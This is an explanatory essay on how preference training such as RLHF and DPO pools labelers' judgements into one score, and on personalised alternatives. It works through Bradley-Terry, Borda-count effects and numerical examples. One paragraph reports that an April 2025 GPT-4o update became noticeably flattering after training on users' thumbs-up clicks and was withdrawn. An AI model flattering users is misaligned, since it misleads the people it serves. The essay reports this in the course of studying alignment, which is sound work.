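# Why responses optimised for the average user fail: conditioning language models on the user and the task

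## What does it mean to optimise a response for the average user?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. Two people can put the same request to an assistant and need different answers. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models adapt to individuals, describes two patients with the same medical question. One is anxious and wants plain language and some reassurance, while the other wants medical terminology and has no strong feelings about tone. Any single answer, however accurate, will serve at least one of them worse than a different accurate answer would.

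Developers usually train assistants on many people's pooled judgements about which of two responses is better. There are two arguments against relying on these judgements. First, users differ, so a response that suits the pool will suit a particular person less the further that person's preferences lie from the average. Second, each person's preferences also change with the task, so learning them once and applying them everywhere won't fix the problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice wants precise technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain words when she asks the same question during a medical emergency of her own.

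These cases are invented, so they show only that such differences can occur. How large the differences are among real people has to be measured, and evidence is mixed on whether adapting to them produces better answers.

A *population-mean response* suits the pooled preferences of all users, with nothing known about the person asking. A *generic response* is what a model actually produces from the prompt alone. Preference training moves generic responses towards the population mean, but other kinds of training also affect them.

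### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out an early version for language models, in which labelers picked the best of four responses to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details a fuller and much-copied version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

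From these pairs the developer fits a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for how good the response is. Nobody has told the network what the right numbers are. It has only the comparisons, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

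$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the two scores are equal, about 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and about 95% when it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

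The language model, written $\pi$, then practises. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would find odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

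KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the language model itself. The reward $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The developer can therefore substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

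### Where the user drops out

Neither method has a variable for the person who made the comparison. The reward model's only inputs are $x$ and $y$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. Their plainest example is the labeler's identity. They imagine a company whose assistant helps students with college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who depended on that information.

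If 60% of comparisons favour response A over response B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, between their scores. The gap is the same whether every labeler is torn and picks A six times in ten, or six labelers in ten always pick A and the other four always pick B. Knowing who is asking would gain nothing in the first case, but in the second it would allow a language model to give each group the response it prefers. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as the same amount of hesitation about a shared scale of quality, and in this sense standard training treats differences between people as noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores.

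A developer also cannot easily undo this later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind them; identifying those types takes rankings of three or more responses. DPO does not solve the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and leaves open whose preferences count.

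How much is lost by pooling labelers' preferences depends on how much of their disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and the InstructGPT figures are ambiguous on this. Pairs of training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. But OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once to save money, so mistakes in those comparisons can't be distinguished from differences in taste. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those in the training groups. This small drop counts in favour of pooling, because most of what the models had learned also applied to new labelers.

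It is weaker evidence about users, though, because OpenAI chose these labelers partly for their agreement with its own researchers and gave them all the same written instructions. The labelers also judged answers to other people's prompts without seeing the context in which anyone would read those answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts labelers, whose judgements become the "human preferences" of the training data, with end users, who range from students wanting homework help to people looking for companionship. Ouyang and colleagues had already written in 2022 that aligning a model to the average labeler may be undesirable where labelers disagree, and suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

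### Whose average is it now?

Training an assistant no longer always depends on a crowd of human labelers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage training recipe, which uses no new human annotation. The earlier stages reward things that software can mostly check, such as a correct proof answer or code that passes its tests. RLHF comes last and handles the open-ended quality that those checks miss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes using DPO mainly to improve reasoning, with training pairs that each contain a model's response and a deliberately worse one.

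In many pipelines, some of the labelers' work is now done by an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates responses in place of people, often against a written list of criteria. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. A judge that knows nothing about the user still gives a response the same score, $r(x,y)$, for everyone, and that score reflects any averaging in the judge's own training.

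Companies also collect reactions from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update made the model noticeably more flattering, probably in part because such clicks can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The clicks came from users rather than contractors, but they were still pooled into one signal. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

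### Three objectives

The alternatives to one score for everyone add inputs. Leaving out the penalty for drift, they compare as follows.

| What the score depends on | Score | What training seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | $r(x,y)$ | one model $\pi(y \mid x)$ that scores well on average |
| Also the user $u$ | $r(x,y;u)$ | a model $\pi(y \mid x,u)$ that scores well for each user |
| Also the task $t$ | $r(x,y;u,t)$ | a model $\pi(y \mid x,u,t)$ that scores well for each user in each task |

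The middle row is the usual definition of personalised alignment, and *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states it in nearly this form. A response chosen this way is *user-conditioned*. In practice, a model cannot take in a whole person, so $u$ stands for a *profile*, a stored description of the user. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) tests several kinds: a couple of paragraphs about the person's background and tastes, a tag that only identifies the person, and a vector learned from the person's past choices.

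The bottom row is *task-conditioned* as well, and Li and colleagues give it a concrete form. For each user and each problem they list the attributes that matter, an attribute being one respect in which responses differ, such as jargon or warmth. Each attribute $j$ gets a value $v_j$ (high jargon or low) and a weight $w_j$ for its importance, with the weights adding up to one. If $g_j(y, v_j)$ is a grade from 0 to 5 for how well the response matches the wanted value, the score is

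$$r(x,y;u,t) = \sum_j w_j \, g_j(y, v_j)$$

Both the values and the weights can change with the user or the problem. A response must also be correct, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

An ordinary model is already partly conditioned on the task, because the prompt $x$ usually states it. Most prompts in the InstructGPT data were direct instructions, such as a request for a story about a wise frog, and a model that has learned $r(x,y)$ will not answer that request in the style of a bug report. But the model does not have the information that the prompt leaves out, such as whether Alice is revising or frightened.

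That makes it worth being exact about what the third objective adds. Take one attribute, say length, and write the amount that user $u$ wants in task $t$ as

$$m + a_u + b_t + c_{u,t}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_u$ is how much this user's preferences generally differ from it, and $b_t$ is how much the task generally shifts everyone's preferences. The remainder, $c_{u,t}$, is the *user-task interaction*, the part that the user's and the task's general effects don't account for when added together. If someone wants answers 100 words shorter than other people do on every task, the interaction is zero, and a single profile plus an ordinary model's estimate of what the task requires would serve that person well. The interaction is large for someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history when most people want the reverse.

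We can't tell from Alice's case which of these is going on. Perhaps nearly everyone wants plainer language in an emergency, in which case her change of mind is part of $b_t$, and a model that could detect the emergency would handle it without knowing anything about Alice. The claim that a fixed profile cannot serve every domain depends on $c_{u,t}$ being large, and examples of people changing their minds between situations are not enough to show that it is.

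### Three meanings of "average"

"Optimised for the average user" can mean at least three things, and they recommend different responses.

Suppose five people ask the same question. Three want a 100-word response and two want a 600-word one. The average is 300 words, a length that none of them wants. Some attributes have no average at all, such as the programming language when half the users want code in Python and half want it in R.

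Optimising for the average user could also mean choosing the response with the highest *average utility*, which is how much users value a response, averaged over all of them. The best length then depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as the length moves away from their ideal. If satisfaction falls with the square of the distance, large misses count disproportionately and 300 words is best, which is also the average of the ideal lengths. If satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance, 100 words is best.

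"Average" can also mean the response that wins the most comparisons. If the five people compare answers of 100, 300 and 600 words, two at a time, and each picks the one closer to their ideal length, the 100-word answer wins 60% of its votes, the 300-word answer 50% and the 600-word answer 40%. Votes record which response a person prefers but not how strongly, so the college assistant could leave the Pell Grant out of its advice and still satisfy most users. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, standard preference training ranks responses by what voting theorists call the Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to the alternatives.

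People who complain that a model "serves the average user" may be objecting to averaging itself, or to training that counts how many users prefer a response when it should weigh how much each user benefits. Only the first problem requires knowing who the user is.

### Style, content and values

Preferences can also concern style, content or values. Style includes length, warmth and the amount of jargon, while content is what the answer includes and leaves out. Values affect which considerations should carry weight in an answer about diet or politics, for example. Li and colleagues stress that adapting to a person goes beyond presentation, since a model answering a frightened patient has to reason about what that patient needs to hear as well as about the diagnosis.

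Compromise works differently for style, content and values. Most style preferences lie on a scale, so a medium-length answer may only mildly disappoint people who wanted a short or long one. With content, a model can sometimes satisfy two groups by including what both want, though this makes the answer longer for everyone. On values, the midpoint may please nobody. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction between length preferences, which a system can sort into short, medium and long, and political outlook, which is too nuanced for a fixed set of options.

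Values are also harder to measure. Tang and colleagues built their dataset around 50 famous people, chosen for their differing views on subjects such as diet and politics, and had GPT‑4 judge which response each would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of those labels, but they were also guessing what the celebrities would prefer. Earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite found that GPT‑4 predicts someone's preferences about as well as a third party does, but less reliably than the person themselves. Length is much easier to check, because users can say whether an answer was too long. A gain from matching the length people like is therefore weak evidence that a model can match their politics, and it doesn't show that a model should do so.

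## Why does one response lose, and which users bear the loss?

Let $\theta_{u,t}$ be the level of one attribute, such as detail, that user $u$ ideally wants in task $t$. As before, it is the sum of an overall average $m$, a user effect, a task effect and an interaction. Suppose also that a response at level $y$ costs the user the squared distance from the ideal, $(y-\theta_{u,t})^2$. If everyone gets the same response whatever the task, the average loss is

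$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta_{u,t})^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_{u,t}) + (y-m)^2$$

This follows from writing $y-\theta_{u,t}$ as $(y-m)+(m-\theta_{u,t})$, squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean average to zero. The term $(y-m)^2$ is zero when $y=m$, so the best single response is the mean, and its average loss is the variance of the ideals. Better training can't remove that variance, because it comes from people wanting different things.

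Better training can remove the $(y-m)^2$ term. If a model writes more than people want on average, a developer can shorten its answers without knowing anything about individuals. In an experiment, a personalised response can therefore beat a generic one merely by being shorter, if nearly everyone wanted a shorter answer.

Users don't share the loss equally. At $y=m$, a user whose ideal is twice as far from the mean as another's loses four times as much. If ideals follow a bell curve, about a third of users have ideals more than one standard deviation from the mean, and they bear 80% of the total loss.

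### Ana and Ben

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, ask equally often about code and about health. On a scale of detail from 0 to 10, these are the levels they want:

| | Code | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The best responses then depend on what the system takes into account:

| Response conditioned on | Ana, code | Ana, health | Ben, code | Ben, health | Average loss |
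|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| User | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Task | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| User and task effects, added | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Each user-task pair | 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

If the response is 6 for everything, the squared misses are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9. Ana's code questions account for 25 of the 36 points lost.

Conditioning on the user alone cuts the loss from 9 to 5, because Ana's average ideal lies two points below the overall mean and Ben's lies two points above it. Conditioning on the task alone also cuts the loss by 4, because the average ideal for code lies two points below the mean and the average for health two points above it. The two reductions add up to 8 because both users ask about both subjects equally often. The remaining loss of 1 comes from the interaction between user and task. Moving from code to health raises Ana's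 ideal by 6 points and Ben's by only 2, but adding the separate user and task effects raises the response by 4 for both, so every response misses by one point.

Some people get worse answers even though the average loss falls. Ana wants 7 for health questions, so the single response of 6 gives her a loss of 1. Conditioning on the user alone gives her 4 for every question, which raises her loss on health questions to 9. Conditioning on the task alone does the same to Ben's code questions.

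A real assistant can usually tell the task from the prompt, so a loss of 5 is a fairer baseline than the 9 in the top row, and information about the user can reduce the loss by at most 5. How the assistant uses that information also matters. If Ana's profile records that she likes detail at level 4, and the assistant applies this to every task, her average loss is 9. It would be only 5 if the assistant ignored her profile and adapted to the task. If the profile instead records that she wants two points less detail than other people do on the same task, her average loss falls to 1.

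Fixed profiles look better for people who mostly do one thing. If Ana asked nine code questions for every health question, her best fixed level would be 1.6 and her average loss only about 3.2. But her health answers would miss by more than five points, and she might care about them more than their one-tenth weight in the average reflects.

All of these figures are calculated as if everyone's ideals were known exactly. In practice the system has to estimate them, and conditioning on the user would increase the loss if the estimates of the user effects had an average squared error above 4.

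### Where else this model appears

Statisticians call this split two-way analysis of variance, and its early uses were in farming trials. In *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, Fisher and Mackenzie (1923) asked whether potato varieties respond differently to different manures. They suspected that many of the apparent differences were only experimental error, which researchers often underestimated. For preferences, users correspond to the varieties and tasks to the manures.

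The same suspicion applies to Ana and Ben. If someone asked Ana again tomorrow, she might want 2 for code instead of 1. With only one measurement for each user and task, an analyst can't distinguish this noise from an interaction without assuming a form for the interaction. Showing that each person's preferences change from task to task in their own way requires measuring the same people on the same tasks more than once.

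The idea that people have an ideal level and prefer whatever is nearer to it comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who began developing his *ideal point model* in 1948–49. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992) explains that people generally want as much money and as little pain as possible, but for temperature or risk they tend to prefer a middling level, which differs from person to person. Coombs later gave as a reason that "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". This fits detail quite well, because each further paragraph of explanation helps a reader less than the one before, while the effort of reading keeps growing, so the best amount lies somewhere in between.

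However, Coombs's model is ordinal. It predicts which of two responses Ana will choose, but not how much worse off she would be with the other, so the squared loss is an extra assumption.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies the ideal point model to language models. It places responses in an abstract space and describes each user's ideal point as a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes. The ideal point is fixed in one version and depends on the prompt in the other, so in the second version Ana's ideal could rise by 6 between code and health while Ben's rises by 2. But Ana's weights on the prototypes stay the same for every prompt, so her ideal can change only in ways that some mixture of the prototypes allows.

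Economists have a related model for choices between a few options, such as which car to buy. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), McFadden and Train credit it to two papers from 1980, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Each option $i$ has attributes $x_i$, and each person has weights $\alpha$ for how much those attributes matter. The weights vary across the population with some distribution $G$, and the probability that a randomly chosen person picks option $i$ is

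$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{x_i\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\alpha}}\, dG(\alpha)$$

With two options and the same weights for everybody, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Letting the weights vary adds the differences between people that standard preference training leaves out. The ideal point model fits too. If people score a response by minus its squared distance from their ideal $\theta$, the difference in score between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

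$$2\theta(y_1-y_2) - (y_1^2-y_2^2)$$

so each person's ideal acts as a personal weight on detail.

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a model of this form can approximate any pattern of choices made by people maximising their own utility, as closely as one likes. However, the theorem doesn't specify which distribution of weights to use. An assistant that had the right distribution would know what proportion of people resemble Ana, but it would need further information to tell that it was talking to her.

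### When the middle pleases nobody

Suppose half of users want a response with detail at level 1, the other half want level 9, and nobody is satisfied with a response more than two levels from their ideal. A response at the mean, level 5, satisfies nobody, while a response at level 1 or 9 satisfies half of them.

Squared loss gives the opposite ranking. A response of 5 gives every user a loss of 16, whereas a response of 1 gives half of them a loss of 0 and the other half 64, for an average of 32. As with the 100-word and 600-word answers earlier, the best choice depends on how bad a miss is. If a half-right answer is useless, as it might be for someone who needs working code in a particular language, the argument for the mean no longer holds, and knowing who is asking matters more, because no single response can satisfy more than half of the users.

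Pooled training can produce this kind of unwanted compromise. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated coffee comparisons by two people, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot. The data recorded which cup was chosen but not who chose it. A model trained on these comparisons produced lukewarm coffee, which neither person liked.

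Dumoulin and colleagues then tried the same thing with a language model and two simulated annotators, one who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and one who liked sentences of 30 to 50. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model built to match either annotator. Each annotator had preferred medium sentences to those at the opposite extreme, so the pooled comparisons didn't count heavily against medium sentences. When they instead simulated one annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both kinds. These experiments show that pooling can create a compromise nobody wants, but they don't show how often real users fall into two such groups.

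A similar failure appears in robot navigation. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), simulated annotators disagreed about which of two goals a robot should go to, and a single Bradley–Terry reward averaged over their preferences.

Disagreement doesn't always produce a compromise, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The paper argues that a shared reward model satisfies neither user because it scores the two responses about equally. But with equal scores, the language model can still give either response, and each response suits one of the users.

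When one group is much larger than the other, the average loss can hide how much the smaller group loses. Suppose 95% of users want 1 and 5% want 9. Under squared loss, the best single response is the mean, 1.4, and the average loss is only about 3, compared with 16 when the groups were equal. Each person in the majority loses 0.16, which they would hardly notice, but each person in the minority loses about 58. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that knowing who was asking would help little.

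So choosing one response for everybody means deciding whether to spread the loss or let a few people bear most of it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that every method of combining conflicting preferences involves value choices. It takes this idea from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to preference training. The coffee example doesn't need the theorem, because any temperature the model chooses determines who gets coffee they dislike.

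### Several attributes at once

People have preferences about formality and structure as well as detail. If the losses on these attributes add up, a response at the mean preference for every attribute has an average loss equal to the sum of the variances, each multiplied by how much people care about that attribute. A user who is slightly unusual in many respects can therefore lose as much as someone who is very unusual in one.

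The position paper emphasises users who are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, and who therefore get a response that is wrong for them in three ways. The number of such users depends on how correlated the preferences are. Suppose 60% of people are in the majority on each attribute, and the model always follows the majority. If the preferences are unrelated, about 22% of users get what they want on all three attributes, and about 6% get it on none. If the same 40% of people are in the minority every time, they get what they want on none of the attributes, while the other 60% get it on all three. In both cases, the model overrides an average of 1.2 preferences per user. Most users have some reason to want a personalised response if the preferences are unrelated. If the same people are always in the minority, the loss falls on one identifiable group, which a developer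 might serve with a second model.

Adding up losses also assumes that a miss on one attribute doesn't change what someone wants on another. Coombs and his wife Lolagene ran into this problem when they studied how many children people wanted. According to Tversky, people's preferences made more sense as an ideal number of children and an ideal balance between the sexes than as separate ideal numbers of boys and girls. Responses probably raise the same problem, because the number of examples someone wants often depends on the answer's length. Treating length and examples as separate attributes could therefore count the same complaint twice, or overlook that a change in one has made up for a miss on the other.

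### When there is little to gain

The argument is weak when people hardly mind getting something other than their ideal. If we multiply the squared distance by a constant $\kappa$ for how much they mind, a small $\kappa$ shrinks every loss in the Ana and Ben example in proportion. This can happen even when annotators often disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that annotators sometimes disagree because the two responses are paraphrases of each other. If people split evenly between two versions of the same answer, giving each person their favourite would achieve almost nothing.

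Conditioning on the user also gains little where people want the same thing. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) says it may be reasonable to assume uniform preferences about factuality and safety, but criticises that assumption for style. If everyone wants a correct drug dose, the variance of the ideals is zero and the best single response is best for each of them. People who all want more accuracy can still disagree about how long an answer they will read to get it. As in the economists' model, they agree on the direction but differ in the weight they give it.

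Squared distance overstates the loss if users can easily correct a response. Someone who gets too much detail can ask for a shorter version and lose only the time it takes to ask and read again. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) analyses a similar problem in American workplace pensions. In its model, an employer sets one default savings rate, and employees lose the squared distance between that rate and their own ideal in each period they keep it. They can switch, but switching takes time and effort. Employees far from the default switch immediately, so their loss stops growing with distance.

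Employees who procrastinate can lose the most when a default is moderately wrong for them. They lose something every month, but not enough to make them switch, so over time they can lose more than colleagues for whom the default was so bad that they switched. An assistant's users might behave similarly, complaining about a response that is ten times too long but putting up with one that is a third too long. The comparison is loose, because an employee needs to switch only once, while a user may have to repeat the correction in every conversation if the assistant doesn't remember it.

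In this model, a default in the middle is best when employees want similar rates. When their ideals differ widely, the employer may do better to set the default towards one end, so that people at the other end switch at once, or to have no default and make everyone choose. Making people choose works best for those inclined to procrastinate. At the company that Carroll and colleagues studied, requiring new employees to choose, rather than enrolling only those who opted in, raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. An assistant could similarly ask how much detail someone wants before answering. It could then learn whether Ana wants 1 or 7 without a profile, but she would have to answer the question each time, and people asking about an unfamiliar subject may not know how much detail they need.

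## Does standard preference training find the response that is best on average?

The last section assumed that a developer who has to give everyone the same response can at least find the one with the highest average utility. Standard preference training doesn't optimise for that response and can miss it even with unlimited data from careful labellers, because votes don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another.

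### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

When Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, they assumed unlimited comparisons, with pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Write $p(a,b)$ for the proportion of comparisons in which people prefer response $a$ to response $b$. Training adjusts the score $r(a)$ until the wins that the model predicts for $a$ match the wins that $a$ actually gets:

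$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest score. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of responses gives the Borda count.

If each person always picks the response they like better, the Borda count is also an average of percentile ranks. A response that someone prefers to 90% of the alternatives gets about 0.9 from that person, whether those alternatives are almost as good or useless.

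This is what goes wrong with the college assistant and the Pell Grant. Suppose 80% of its customers are well off and 20% are low-income students, and that reading about the grant lowers each well-off customer's utility by one unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but it wins only 20% of the votes, so the reward model scores it lower than leaving the grant out. The votes would be the same even if each low-income student gained 2,000 units.

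Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that training can rank responses in the wrong order even when, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility. A Borda count adds up a response's margins against all the others, so a response can lose narrowly to a rival and still rank above it by winning more heavily against other responses.

The two rankings agree when, roughly speaking, people's disagreement is equally large and has the same shape for every response. That is plausible if the disagreement comes from careless labeling. It fails for advice about the grant, because students differ over that advice far more than over most other things the assistant might tell them.

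Giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Short, medium or long

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which no group is in the majority. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths, and value them as follows:

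| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but training scores them highest if each user votes according to the Bradley–Terry model with these values. Against a short summary, a medium one gets the votes of 73.1% of type A, 4.7% of type B and 73.1% of type C, which averages 50.3%. Against a long summary, the figures for A and B swap, so the average is again 50.3%. Short and long summaries tie with each other, so medium has the highest Borda count, which is why training scores it highest.

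Type B would gain three points if the summary were short instead of medium, while A and C would each lose one. The votes of A and C outweigh B's because the logistic curve flattens out. Tripling the gap from one point to three raises the chance of voting for the better response only from 73% to 95%.

How much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimises. The reward model scores medium summaries only about 0.013 higher than the other lengths. If the starting model writes all three lengths equally often, and the penalty for drifting from it has weight $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes medium summaries about 36% of the time and users get an average reward of 1.21. A model trained on the true averages would write medium summaries less than 2% of the time, and users would get an average of 1.33. With no penalty for drift, standard training would produce only medium summaries,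 and the average would fall to 1.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of aggregation could be one reason models feel like "the safe average", along with deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from the theory, and other parts of training could also make models bland.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't necessarily help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majority votes if a single evaluator labels each pair. A response that beats every rival head to head then ranks first, which a Borda count doesn't guarantee. But the medium summary beats both of its rivals head to head, so following the majority would lead to the same choice.

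### The winner can depend on what it was compared with

A Borda count also depends on how often each response appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and three responses, which I call P, Q and R in the table below.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Q has the highest average, and it beats P in 50.2% of comparisons. But P beats R 57% of the time and Q beats R only 52% of the time, so P looks better relative to Q the more often R appears. If P and Q appear equally often, training ranks Q highest when R makes up 2% of the sampled responses but P highest when R makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake.

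To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated the answer options as responses. They estimated how much each political group valued each option, then varied how often the options were compared with each other. The Borda ranking could change for 306 of the questions, about 20%, and the top option could change for 136. For half of those 306, a modest shift in the sampling was enough to change the ranking. The example of P, Q and R is therefore not a rare exception, though the percentages don't carry over to chatbot responses because they come from survey answers with estimated values.

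### What anonymous votes leave out

Changing how votes are counted can't fully solve the problem. Suppose half of users prefer response X, half prefer Y, and each always votes for their favourite. X's supporters might care ten times as much as Y's, or the reverse. The votes are the same either way, but X has the higher average utility in the first case and Y in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to noisy votes, under any continuous model of how people choose.

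Standard preference training can miss the best average response even for one person. The proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. If one writes slightly better jokes and the other gives much better medical advice, each wins one comparison, and someone still has to say which improvement matters more.

Developers can still detect that hidden context is affecting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which replaces the single score for each response with a distribution of scores, described by a mean and a variance, for example. The variance is meant to capture disagreement caused by hidden context, so more data won't necessarily reduce it. They also compute the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain, from 0 to 1.

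The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-variance version, responses accounted for 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the combined data. The lower figure shows that the method detected the conflict, even though the reward model wasn't given the instruction each labeler had followed.

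The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that a response some labelers would strongly reject got a low score. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One distributional model, scored this way, did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

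That caution is better suited to questions of safety than to questions of taste. In the summary example, everyone gives the medium summary a 1, but each of the others gets a 0 from two of the three user types, so avoiding low scores would favour the medium summary even more strongly. Distributional learning also still uses anonymous comparisons, so the impossibility proof applies to its averages too.

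Getting closer to the true average takes more information about the labelers. Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing that the same person made two comparisons helps. With enough of these linked comparisons, a developer can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user labels every pair of responses, training only on the pairs where all types agree recovers the best single model exactly in the limit of unlimited data. This discards a lot of data, but Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, no method of the same direct kind can use the disagreements and still guarantee the right answer. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this trade-off, but requires more training and storage.

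They tested the agreement-based approach on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of user who wanted long, short and medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Ordinary training was already right most of the time in this test, so the flaw in its objective lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

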